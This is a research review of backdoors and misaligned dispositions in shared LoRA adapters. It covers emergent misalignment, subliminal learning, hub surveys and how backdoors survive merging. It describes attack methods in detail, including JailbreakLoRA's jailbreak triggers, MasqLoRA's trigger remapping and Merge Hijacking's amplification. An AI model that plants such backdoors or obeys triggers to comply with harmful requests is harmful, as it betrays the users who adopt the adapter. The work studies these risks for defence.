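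The adapter's rank affected the backdoor more than it affected the intended skill. With the same amount of doctored data, the average attack success rate was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy stayed at 95–96%. An adapter's limited capacity can therefore weaken a backdoor before it reduces task performance. But the attacker chooses the rank, so this offers users little protection unless they refuse adapters above a certain rank.

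A larger base model made the attack easier. Qwen 2.5 7B needed about a third less doctored data than the 1.5B version for a reliable backdoor. With one small amount of doctored data, the smaller model had no backdoor, while three training runs on the larger one gave success rates from 3% to 58%. Results near the threshold vary so much because some doctored examples teach the backdoor better than others. This variation is less of a problem for an attacker, who can train several adapters and upload the one that works.

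### When the skill and the backdoor interfere

In Lelle's task, the adapter only has to give a different one-word answer when it sees the trigger. In harder combinations, the useful skill and the backdoor can interfere with each other. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakLoRA*, criticize earlier attacks for pursuing a high success rate and neglecting the downstream skills that make people adopt an adapter. Their adapters have several skills, and a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

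Training such an adapter means reducing the sum of two errors, L(task) + L(attack). If one error is much larger, it dominates the updates and the adapter learns the other function less well. Reducing the two errors can also require opposite changes to the same weights. Wei and colleagues rescale the errors so that neither dominates, and remove the part of each update that works against the other. They also train the model to begin a triggered answer with a phrase of agreement, which the rest of the answer tends to follow.

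Wei and colleagues report that their attack's success rate is 16.0% better than that of the best earlier LoRA attacks, and that its performance on ordinary tasks is 16.5% better on average. An earlier workshop version of *JailbreakLoRA* gave 10% and 20%. These figures compare malicious adapters with each other, so they don't show how a malicious adapter would compare with an honest one, which is the choice a user would face.

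The conflict is most visible in image generation. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, built adapters that draw cars normally but draw a cat, a dog or a plane when the user puts a certain common adjective before the word "car". When they only added doctored examples to the training data, the backdoor worked about 5% of the time. Prompts with and without the adjective differ by one word, so their internal representations are close, yet the adapter has to produce completely different pictures. Low-rank updates are bad at making such a sharp, local change, although they handle broad, smooth changes well.

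Their solution, MasqLoRA, changes how the model interprets the prompt. An image model has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and an image network, which draws from those numbers. MasqLoRA trains the adapter so that the text encoder represents the triggered phrase almost the same way as "cat". The image network can already draw a cat, so it has much less to learn. The attack success rate rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging what each picture showed.

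These rates come from thousands of images for each target, a far larger test than those in the language-model studies. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, however, the MasqLoRA adapter has 28 million weights, compared with 15 million for the simply poisoned adapter and 11 million for the honest one. Some of the gain could come from this extra capacity, although the success rate was also low when Lyu and colleagues switched off the part of the training that moves the phrase's meaning. With the MasqLoRA adapter, ordinary pictures matched their prompts slightly less well than with an honest adapter, scoring 31.4 against 32.4.

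The 99.8% also applies only to objects. In a second experiment, the adapters imitated artistic styles and, when triggered, produced violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing pictures. The success rate ranged from 75% to 88%, depending on the style and the type of picture.

### Comparing models and tasks

| Study | Base model | Advertised skill | Attack success rate | Ordinary score, clean → backdoored |
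|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2024) | Llama 2 7B | Coding | 85% | 19.8% → 19.4% |
| Liu and colleagues (2024) | Llama 2 7B | Mathematics | 92.5% | 30.2% → 29.9% |
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Spotting prompt injections | 100% | 95.7% → 95.7% |
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5 7B | Spotting prompt injections | 100% | 98.1% → 97.4% |
| Lelle | Llama 3.2 1B | Spotting prompt injections | 71% | 98.0% → 94.8% |
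| Lyu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Drawing cars | 99.8% | 32.4 → 31.4 (image match) |
| Lyu and colleagues | SDXL | Drawing cars | 99.6% | 32.6 → 32.0 (image match) |

The three rows for Lelle use the same trigger and the same amount of doctored data. The success rates can't be compared across studies, because success may mean a wrong one-word label, a brand name somewhere in an answer, or a picture of the wrong object. The losses in the last column are more useful. Most are small, and the largest, on Llama 3.2 1B, is about four answers in a test of 116. Someone might notice that difference by comparing the adapter with a version trained without the doctored data, but a person who downloads an adapter from a hub has no such version and sees only a filter that is right about 95% of the time.

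### From the laboratory to the hub

All the language models in these studies are small. The largest is Llama 3 8B, one of three models that Wei and colleagues used, according to seminar slides from the Beijing Institute of Technology (满, 2026, *基于大模型微调的后门攻击*). Hugging Face's own adapters of November 2026 are for a model with 27 billion weights. Lelle's comparison of two Qwen models suggests that size will not protect users, but two sizes from one family are weak evidence of a trend. The tasks are also narrower than much of what people now use models for. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps, and a backdoor that changes one word or one picture in a test might not keep the agent following a harmful plan through all of them.

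A more serious gap lies in how researchers measure success. They choose the trigger and then put it into every triggered test input. On a hub, the expected number of harmful events is roughly

N · m · q · s

where N is the number of people who use the adapter, m the number of inputs each gives it, q the share of inputs that contain the trigger and s the attack success rate. The experiments measure s and leave the other three open. Suppose 50 people each ask an adapter 1,000 questions, and the backdoor always works. If one question in 100,000 contains the trigger, the expected number of harmful answers is 0.5. If one in 1,000 does, it is 50. The attacker can raise q with a more common trigger, but the backdoor then becomes easier to find by accident or in a benchmark.

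For some adapters, the attacker controls q directly. Lelle's filter reads messages from outsiders, so an attacker who knows that a company uses it can send the trigger at any time. The attack would need only one download by the right company. The same may hold for any model that reads incoming email, web pages or documents. When only the user can supply the trigger, as in a private role-play chat, the attacker has to guess what the user will write.

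None of the experiments uploaded an adapter to a hub to see whether people would download it, which would have been hard to do ethically. The researchers who build these attacks argue that usefulness drives downloads, as Liu and colleagues already did in 2024. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues concede that an attacker can't control whether users download an adapter or use its trigger. They therefore give the attacker the simpler goal of producing many useful, backdoored adapters, and assume that users will try some of them. They also cite earlier work in which almost any reasonable phrase could serve as the trigger, so an attacker can pick one that people are likely to type.

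Lyu and colleagues add that a single popular adapter on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, can get hundreds of thousands or millions of downloads. But most files on Hugging Face get few downloads, so a new upload is unlikely to spread that far. An adapter's usefulness also depends on the alternatives. In the 2024 experiments, the backdoored adapters beat the base model by about two percentage points in most cases and did roughly as well as the clean adapters. An attacker would need either a skill that nobody else offers or some other way to stand out, such as a misleading name or false popularity. The criminals behind the fake models of 2026 used both without offering a working model.

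*JailbreakLoRA* comes closest to testing adoption. It reports that a real recommender system, a program that picks adapters automatically, selected adapters made with the paper's method more often than those made with other attack methods. This supports the view that better task performance helps a malicious adapter get chosen, at least by software. The reported comparison is among malicious adapters, so it doesn't show how often the system, or a person, would choose one over a harmless adapter that performs equally well.

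## Can an adapter spread a general misaligned disposition?

Unlike a backdoor, a misaligned disposition doesn't require a trigger or an attacker. It appears as a somewhat higher rate of bad answers across many kinds of prompt. Ordinary models occasionally give alarming answers, so a single one is weak evidence. But if a base model gives one such answer in a thousand, and thirty in a thousand with an adapter loaded, the adapter has changed the model's behavior.

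Without a trigger, the expected number of bad answers from N users with m inputs each is N · m · p, where p is the share of answers that are bad. For 50 people with 1,000 questions each, p = 1% gives 500 bad answers, compared with 0.5 for the rare-trigger backdoor in the earlier example. But users would notice many of the 500, so a disposition that strong would probably not stay hidden for long. The dispositions most likely to spread unnoticed are those that rarely produce bad answers, or that produce ones users can't recognize as harmful, such as slightly wrong medical advice.

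### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Betley's team measured misalignment by asking eight open questions many times and having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions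 fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley's team also trained a copy of the model on secure code, and it did not become misaligned. As a second control, they used training examples in which users asked for the insecure code for educational purposes, and the model did not seem misaligned then either. So the flawed code alone did not explain the result. It seemed to matter that the assistant in the original examples was harming users who had not asked for flawed code.

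In their own experiments, Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to finish a neutral sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

### How small the adapter can be

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with ordinary text instead of code. Their training sets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with the financial data and also saw a large rise in misaligned answers.

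The LoRA formula suggests why a general disposition needs so little capacity. A rank-1 adapter has one row a and one column b, and it changes a matrix's output by α · b(a · x) when the internal state is x. A backdoor needs a · x to single out triggered inputs, but for a disposition a · x can have roughly the same value c on every input. The adapter then adds roughly the same vector, αc · b, each time and doesn't have to tell inputs apart.

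Turner and colleagues released their adapters publicly, so other researchers can test them. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested them with an indirect measure of how strongly a model prefers harmless tasks to harmful ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the sports and finance adapters reversed the preference and the medical one erased it. On Qwen 2.5 14B, rank-1 adapters removed about half of it and rank-32 adapters removed considerably more. These adapters carry misaligned dispositions in the form that people share on hubs, although Turner and colleagues labeled them as misaligned.

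### Replications and failures to replicate

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where misaligned responses on a test of deception rose by 23 percentage points. They had much less success with 12 open models, for which they trained LoRA adapters on insecure and secure code, using two random seeds for each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code in both runs. Three models showed the effect in one run, and seven never did. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were also the only instruction-trained models in the set with more than 200 billion weights, far more than most hobbyists can run.

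*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same insecure code. The table below shows its results and Betley's figures as reported in that paper.

| Model | Training data | Method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (Betley) | Insecure code | OpenAI's service, details not public | About 50% |
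| GPT-4o (Betley) | Insecure code | OpenAI's service, details not public | About 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Betley) | Insecure code | LoRA | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Drake and Eberstadt) | Insecure code | LoRA | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Drake and Eberstadt) | Insecure code | Full fine-tuning | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Drake and Eberstadt) | Bad medical advice | Full fine-tuning | About 19% |

Betley's rates exclude incoherent answers, while Drake and Eberstadt's include them in the total, so small differences between the two are not meaningful. The tenfold gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is more trustworthy because it comes from one set of measurements. In a separate pair of LoRA runs, training on insecure code gave a rate of 2.1%, compared with 0.1% for secure code. If the tenfold gap held for other models, LoRA, which nearly all adapter authors use, would be riskier than full fine-tuning when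 the training data is flawed code. Training on openly bad advice produces broad misalignment with both methods.

The broadest comparison so far is from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained adapters for eight open models on 13 datasets, 104 adapters in all, and measured eight kinds of bad behavior on 3,202 test items. They left out items from the adapter's own subject, because bad medical answers from an adapter trained on bad medical advice are no surprise. For each behavior they calculated

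Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the base model's rate of bad answers and r′ the rate with the adapter. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer is now bad. Matched adapters, trained on the same prompts with good answers, stayed near zero.

The average Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and around 0.2 for four smaller Qwen and Gemma models. It was 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. Model size had no clear effect, which seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein. But all of these models have fewer than 200 billion weights, and most of the datasets contain something other than code.

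Across 13 bad datasets, Qwen3.8-27B's rate of bad answers rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. This result matters for hubs because the model is the base of Hugging Face's own harness adapters and of many recent derivatives. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the change may have been small because of the model's unusual design, which let their adapters reach the attention part in only 16 of its 64 layers. That explanation is uncertain, because the harness adapters greatly improved the same model's score on command-line tasks. Domingues and colleagues trained each adapter once, with one configuration, and a different configuration might have had more effect.

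Other evidence also suggests that emergent misalignment is fragile. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an earlier study of open models that found misalignment rates well under 1%. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers tried to train six misaligned models for another purpose, using ordinary chat for half of each dataset. Only one, Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

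The standard questions can also miss real changes. Averaged over Domingues and colleagues' eight models, the insecure-code adapters scored 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, yet their Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Adapters trained on bad mathematics also scored 0.00 but had a Δ of 0.31 for deception. Some of the failures to replicate may therefore have occurred because the questions didn't test the behaviors that changed.

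### Why a narrow task has broad effects

The leading explanation is that a base model has already learned to imitate many kinds of character from the books and websites in its training data. Fine-tuning on harmful answers could strengthen a character who harms people in general, because that makes the examples easier to predict than learning a rule about security flaws would. Drake and Eberstadt tested part of this idea. They found a direction in the internal states of a misaligned Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another model that shared only the original pretraining. That model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, versus about 1.1% with random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on openly harmful data cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so about half the effect must come from something else.

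Drake and Eberstadt think LoRA's limited capacity explains the tenfold gap. In their view, full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the narrow habit of writing insecure code, while a low-rank adapter shifts the model's whole character because that is an easier change to learn.

The base model's tendencies also matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal states before the harmful training partly predict how aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. Two carelessly trained adapters for the same base model may therefore give misaligned answers to some of the same questions, even if their creators have no connection.

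### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

A disposition can also depend on context, much like a backdoor. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, up to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, on topics well beyond cooking.

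They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt also told it to format the answer like a piece of code, the rate was 25%, and still 22% when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure. The models had learned to behave badly in settings that resembled the bad examples, although nobody had planted a trigger. The same happened with GPT-4.1 and the "educational" data that Betley's team had considered a safe control.

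This result complicates checking a hub's adapters with general questions. Most people who download a coding adapter will send it code, and that is when a disposition learned from bad code would appear. Mixing in chat data, as careful developers often do, may hide the problem from a tester without removing it for those users. Dubiński and colleagues did find lower rates in mixtures with less bad data, so dilution helps somewhat.

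### Subliminal learning

The models described so far all learned from visibly bad examples. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the remaining answers and ask it to name its favorite animal. The student names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

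Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and showed that misalignment can spread the same way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that backdoors can too. Filtering the data for harmful content doesn't help, because it contains none.

The effect depends on a shared starting point, for a reason that a short calculation makes clear. Let f(θ) be a model's outputs on some text when its weights are θ. Teacher and student both start at θ₀, and acquiring the trait has moved the teacher's weights by a small step Δ. The teacher's outputs are then

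f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + JΔ

where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, with squared error as the measure, moves the student's weights by

δ = η · Jᵀ(JΔ)

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the two movements is

Δ · δ = η · |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind. If the student starts from different weights, its table J is different too, and nothing guarantees that copying the teacher's numbers will also copy its preferences.

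In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much the shared start matters. They used very small Pythia language models, some of which differ only in their initial random weights or in the order of their training data. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was, and the typical size of the rise in those cases.

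| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same finished base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can transfer between models without a shared base model, but the transfer is far weaker and less reliable. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training text covers a broad range of subjects.

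Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that the effect rises and then falls as the adapter's rank increases, and that it vanishes under full fine-tuning. A preference for wolves rose from 9% to 50% at rank 32, but only when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) was the same in training and testing. With an empty system prompt, it was 13%. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel. Tang and colleagues found the effect under full fine-tuning, but only in a model with 160 million weights. This dispute matters less for adapter hubs, since nearly all adapters are LoRAs and many people leave a model's default system prompt in place.

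### Derivatives that learn from each other

Hubs meet the main condition for subliminal learning unusually well because many derivatives share exactly the same base model. Developers also often train new models on text generated by existing ones. Suppose a popular adapter has a misaligned disposition. Someone uses it to write practice problems, removes every objectionable answer and publishes the dataset. Another person trains a new adapter for the same base model on that data. The disposition could pass to the second adapter, even though its author never downloaded the first and could find nothing wrong with the dataset.

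Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how far a trait can spread this way. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on those numbers, had that copy write more numbers, and continued for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, while the base model never did. The next generation mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. After the first step, each generation's rate was on average about 90% of the previous one's.

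With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation model never mentioned owls, but its internal states had shifted toward those of the owl-loving models on every question. When the researchers added that shift to the unmodified base model, it began to mention owls, even with the empty prompt. A behavioral test can therefore miss a trait that the model has partly kept.

These chains are close to a best case for transmission. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, and each student learned from only one source. On a hub, one carrier's output would usually make up a small part of a mixed dataset, and Vo and colleagues leave the effect of such mixing as an open question. Most of the 2026 experiments also concern harmless preferences in small models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that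 a student may acquire a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same trait, so testing only for the original trait can underestimate transmission. Still, copying or merging the weights passes on a disposition much more directly, and subliminal learning is probably a minor route by comparison.

### Accident and intent

A well-meaning person could publish a misaligned adapter if its training data contained enough incorrect advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every dataset made the model broadly misaligned, and subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. Even careful uploaders are more likely to overlook subtle errors. For example, someone who trained a health adapter on answers from a weak model might never know that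 many were wrong.

More reassuringly, Drake and Eberstadt report that the same study found GPT-4o became misaligned only when about 25% of the health advice was wrong, or about 75% of the code was insecure. A very poor health dataset could plausibly contain that much harmful advice, but somebody would probably notice if three-quarters of a coding dataset were insecure. However, these thresholds apply to misalignment on general questions. Dubiński and colleagues found context-dependent misalignment in models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code. Domingues and colleagues also list experiments in which a model became misaligned after training on harmless-looking data that an uploader could hardly screen for, such as statements of unusual aesthetic preferences.

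Training for too long adds to the risk. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models had learned 93% of the task, on average, before misalignment appeared. An uploader who keeps training to gain the last few points on a benchmark may therefore also make the adapter misaligned, and the benchmark won't show it.

An attacker might favor a general misaligned disposition because it has no trigger for an investigator to find, and the uploader can plausibly blame bad data. But the attacker can't choose whom it harms or when, and strong versions are easy to notice. A backdoor would better suit an attacker who wants a particular result. Hidden dispositions on hubs are therefore more likely to be accidental, unlike the changes in "uncensored" models, whose creators advertise them.

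### How common such adapters are

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many community uploads have a general misaligned disposition. The closest thing to a survey is *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez et al., 2026), which compared 213 Hugging Face adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B with their base models on 1,523 test prompts in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. A language model scored each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request).

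Yoshida and colleagues counted a category as changed if its average score moved by at least 0.08. In their test sets, 44–65% of the combinations of adapter and category had the most common label, which was almost certainly "largely unchanged". By this measure, adapters changed how the model handled harmful requests in roughly half of the combinations, in one direction or the other. Many of these changes may be noise. The smallest category has 20 prompts, so a single answer that moves by two points shifts the average by 0.1, which is enough to count as a change.

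The more important limitation is that being willing to obey a harmful request is different from tending to cause harm unasked. Rao and colleagues tried StrongREJECT, one of the four benchmarks Yoshida and colleagues used, on their emergently misaligned models. The models' handling of harmful requests hardly changed, even though they answered innocent questions badly. The survey could therefore have counted an adapter with a general misaligned disposition as "largely unchanged".

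*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face but safety-tested only three or four per base model, chosen from those with the best documentation. Careless uploaders probably write poor documentation, so this sample can't show how common accidental misalignment is.

A proper survey would draw adapters at random, with extra weight on popular ones. It would ask each adapter and its base model the same harmless questions on many subjects, leaving out the adapter's own subject when testing for broad misalignment. It would measure ability separately so that a weakened model isn't counted as misaligned. It would also include a second set of questions phrased like the adapter's likely training data, to catch dispositions that depend on context.

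The number of answers collected from each adapter limits how weak a disposition such a survey could detect. At the 3.4% rate that Drake and Eberstadt measured for LoRA, 1,000 answers would contain about 34 misaligned ones, compared with about one at their control's rate of 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.3% there would be about three, which is hard to distinguish from the judge's mistakes. If the survey found no misaligned adapters among 300 chosen at random, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of adapters have a disposition strong enough for it to detect. That would take 300,000 answers from the adapters, plus those from the base models. Schreiber and Goldstein scored more than a million for their study, so a university group could do this.

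## Does a hidden behavior survive merging, retraining and compression?

Many people use an adapter only after someone else has merged it with other models, trained it further or rounded its weights to save memory. Any of these steps could destroy a hidden behavior by accident. If the behavior survives, a carrier (a model or adapter that contains it) passes it on to its derivatives, so a survey of adapters as uploaded would miss part of the problem. Researchers have measured survival mostly for backdoors, and most thoroughly for merging.

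### How merging dilutes a backdoor

Suppose that, on a prompt containing the trigger, a clean model prefers the normal answer to the attacker's by 2 units, where the units measure the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. The backdoor adds 6 units to the attacker's answer at full strength. Someone now merges the carrier with clean models and gives it weight w. If the other models have no effect on this choice, the balance in favor of the attacker's answer is

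6w − 2

| Models in an equal average | w | Balance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier alone | 1 | +4 | Attacker's |
| Two | 1/2 | +1 | Attacker's |
| Three | 1/3 | 0 | At the threshold |
| Four | 1/4 | −0.5 | Normal |

As the adapter's weight in the merge, w, gets smaller, the backdoor weakens gradually, but on any one prompt it stops working abruptly. A backdoor of strength s overcomes a preference of m units only when w is greater than m/s. An attacker who doubles the strength to 12 lowers this threshold from 1/3 to 1/6, so the backdoor also works in a five-way average, where w is 1/5. Success rates fall between 0 and 100% because m varies from prompt to prompt. If m is 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half, the original backdoor adds 1.5 units in a four-way merge and works only on the first half.

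Many merges are not equal averages. Task arithmetic, a common method, multiplies each model's difference from the base model by a fixed number and adds up the results. With the usual multiplier of 0.3, the balance is −0.2 however many models are merged. The shortcut of averaging two adapters' thin matrices separately leaves each adapter's own correction at a quarter of its strength. This lowers the balance further, to −0.5 in a merge of only two, apart from the unpredictable effect of the mixed terms.

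Real networks differ from the example in several ways. Their layers contain non-linear steps, so halving a correction doesn't exactly halve its effect on the answer. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a picture that fooled an image classifier when the carrier's weight was 0 or 1, but not when it was 0.3. The other models in a merge can also push toward either answer. Some triggers exploit a weakness already in the base model, so the clean model favors the normal answer only slightly or not at all, and almost any carrier weight is enough for the trigger to work.

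### When a stranger does the merging

Zhang and colleagues experimented on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. They fine-tuned copies of it for separate tasks, such as recognizing cars, pets or traffic signs, and merged six of them, one of which contained a backdoor. Before merging, four established kinds of backdoor worked 89–100% of the time. After merging by any of five methods, none worked more than 28.3% of the time. The success rate of the simplest kind, which links a fixed patch in the picture to a wrong label, fell from 100% to 5% or less.

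The team then built a backdoor to withstand merging. They picked a patch that already tended to fool the base model, and trained the carrier so that the patch would also work at weights between the base model's and the carrier's. On one task, each measure alone gave a success rate of about 20% after task arithmetic, while using both gave 98%. The rate fell from 100% with two merged models to 92.5% with eight. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within 0.2 percentage points of that of a clean merge.

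Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, gave the carrier a weight of only 0.1 and merged it with nine clean image models for the same task. A plain backdoor then worked only 0.2–0.3% of the time, as the linear example's balance of −1.4 predicts. BadMerging's backdoor still worked 27% of the time on one set of pictures and 84% on another. Pawlak and colleagues also subtracted a clean model's weights from a carrier's to isolate what the backdoor had added, which they call a backdoor vector. When they combined several of these vectors and kept only the changes that agreed, the success rates rose to 97% and nearly 100%.

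These high rates overstate how well a backdoor survives merging. Triggers of BadMerging's kind also worked on merges that contained no carrier, because they exploit the base model. Part of their success therefore comes from a weakness that users would have without downloading anything malicious. For a plain trigger, which does need a carrier, combining vectors raised the success rate only to 12% and 29%, and the rate varied widely between runs.

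Pawlak and colleagues leave language models as an open question, but Yuan, Xu and colleagues had already run a similar experiment on them in *Merge Hijacking* (2025). They merged a Llama 3 8B carrier with two clean models trained on other tasks. The backdoor made the model answer any input containing the trigger with one fixed word.

| Merge method | Plain backdoor, before → after | *Merge Hijacking*, before → after |
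|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 100% → 0% | 100% → 92.6% |
| DARE | 100% → 0% | 100% → 94.6% |
| DELLA | 100% → 0% | 100% → 95.4% |

The last three methods discard some of each model's changes before adding up the rest. Yuan and colleagues' attack also worked more than 90% of the time on Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B after merging. It isolates the weight changes that produce the backdoor, drops many of the smaller ones, amplifies the rest and adds them to the base model before training the advertised skill. In the linear example, this amplification corresponds to raising the 6.

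At the strongest amplification that Yuan and colleagues tried, the merged model's accuracy on the two clean models' tasks fell from about 85% to 70% and 75%. At the setting they preferred, accuracy on those tasks fell by a point or less, and accuracy on the carrier's own task was 74.4%, compared with 77.8% in a clean merge. When they amplified an earlier attack until it survived all four methods, the carrier could no longer do its advertised task at all, so nobody would have chosen it for a merge. The linear picture doesn't explain why, without amplification, their own backdoor always worked on the other two tasks but never on the carrier's.

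A carrier share of 0.2 in the merge was enough for a high success rate, but smaller shares made the backdoor unreliable. Success rates also varied with the kind of trigger, from about 54% to 100%. The rate was still about 96% when the backdoor had to give the wrong answer to the task, which is harder than producing one fixed word. Yuan and colleagues also report success in a merge with mathematics models published by others, including one from NVIDIA.

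A crude backdoor will probably do nothing in an average of several models, so an attacker who wants a backdoor to survive merging has to build it for that purpose. At least two teams have shown how. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a further possibility, a backdoor that stays inactive until someone merges the model containing it.

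### One backdoor merged into many adapters

The attacker can also do the merging, and then doesn't have to guess the other components or the weights. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues trained an adapter that carries only a backdoor and changes just the feed-forward matrices, where they had found most of the effect in their 2024 experiments. They then merged it with adapters already trained for other tasks, without further training.

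If the task adapter changes only attention matrices and the backdoor adapter changes only feed-forward matrices, merging them can leave both sets of changes intact. In the linear example, w stays at 1. When Liu and colleagues merged task and backdoor adapters that covered the same matrices, the backdoor worked 55% of the time on average on Llama 3.1 8B. With the feed-forward backdoor adapter, it worked 96% of the time. Separation can't fully explain the higher rate, because the backdoor still worked 95% of the time when the task adapters also changed the feed-forward matrices.

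The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, give hostile answers or refuse to help. The table shows averages over these behaviors and over several kinds of task adapter.

| Base model | Skill | Score before merge | Score after merge | Backdoor success after merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Commonsense reasoning | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical questions | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
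| Llama 3.1 8B | Programming | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Commonsense reasoning | 86.2% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Medical questions | 60.0% | 53.3% | 98.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Programming | 34.3% | 19.7% | 98.5% |

The programming adapters lost a fifth of their score on Llama and more than two-fifths on Mistral, a difference that a user would see by comparing the merged file with the original adapter. On Llama, the loss in commonsense reasoning came almost entirely from adapters that change only two of the four attention matrices, the query and key matrices. Their score fell to 76%. The other four kinds of adapter, which are the ones Liu and colleagues found most often on Hugging Face, stayed at about 87%, so merging barely lowered the reasoning scores of the most common kinds.

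*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* repeats the experiment on Qwen3 4B. The model refused 98–99% of harmful requests before the merge with the backdoor adapter and 9–10% after it. The same test on Llama 3.2 3B is uninformative because that model refused almost nothing even before the merge. The reported rates don't separate requests with the trigger from requests without it, so part of the drop on Qwen may be a general loss of refusals.

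With this merging method, it takes much less work to plant one backdoor in many adapters. An attacker who trains a separate malicious adapter for each of K skills needs K datasets and K training runs. An attacker who merges instead trains once and adds the result to K skill adapters that other people have already trained. Continuing to train each finished adapter on backdoor data also takes fairly little compute, but on Llama it cut the commonsense score from 87.5% to 41%.

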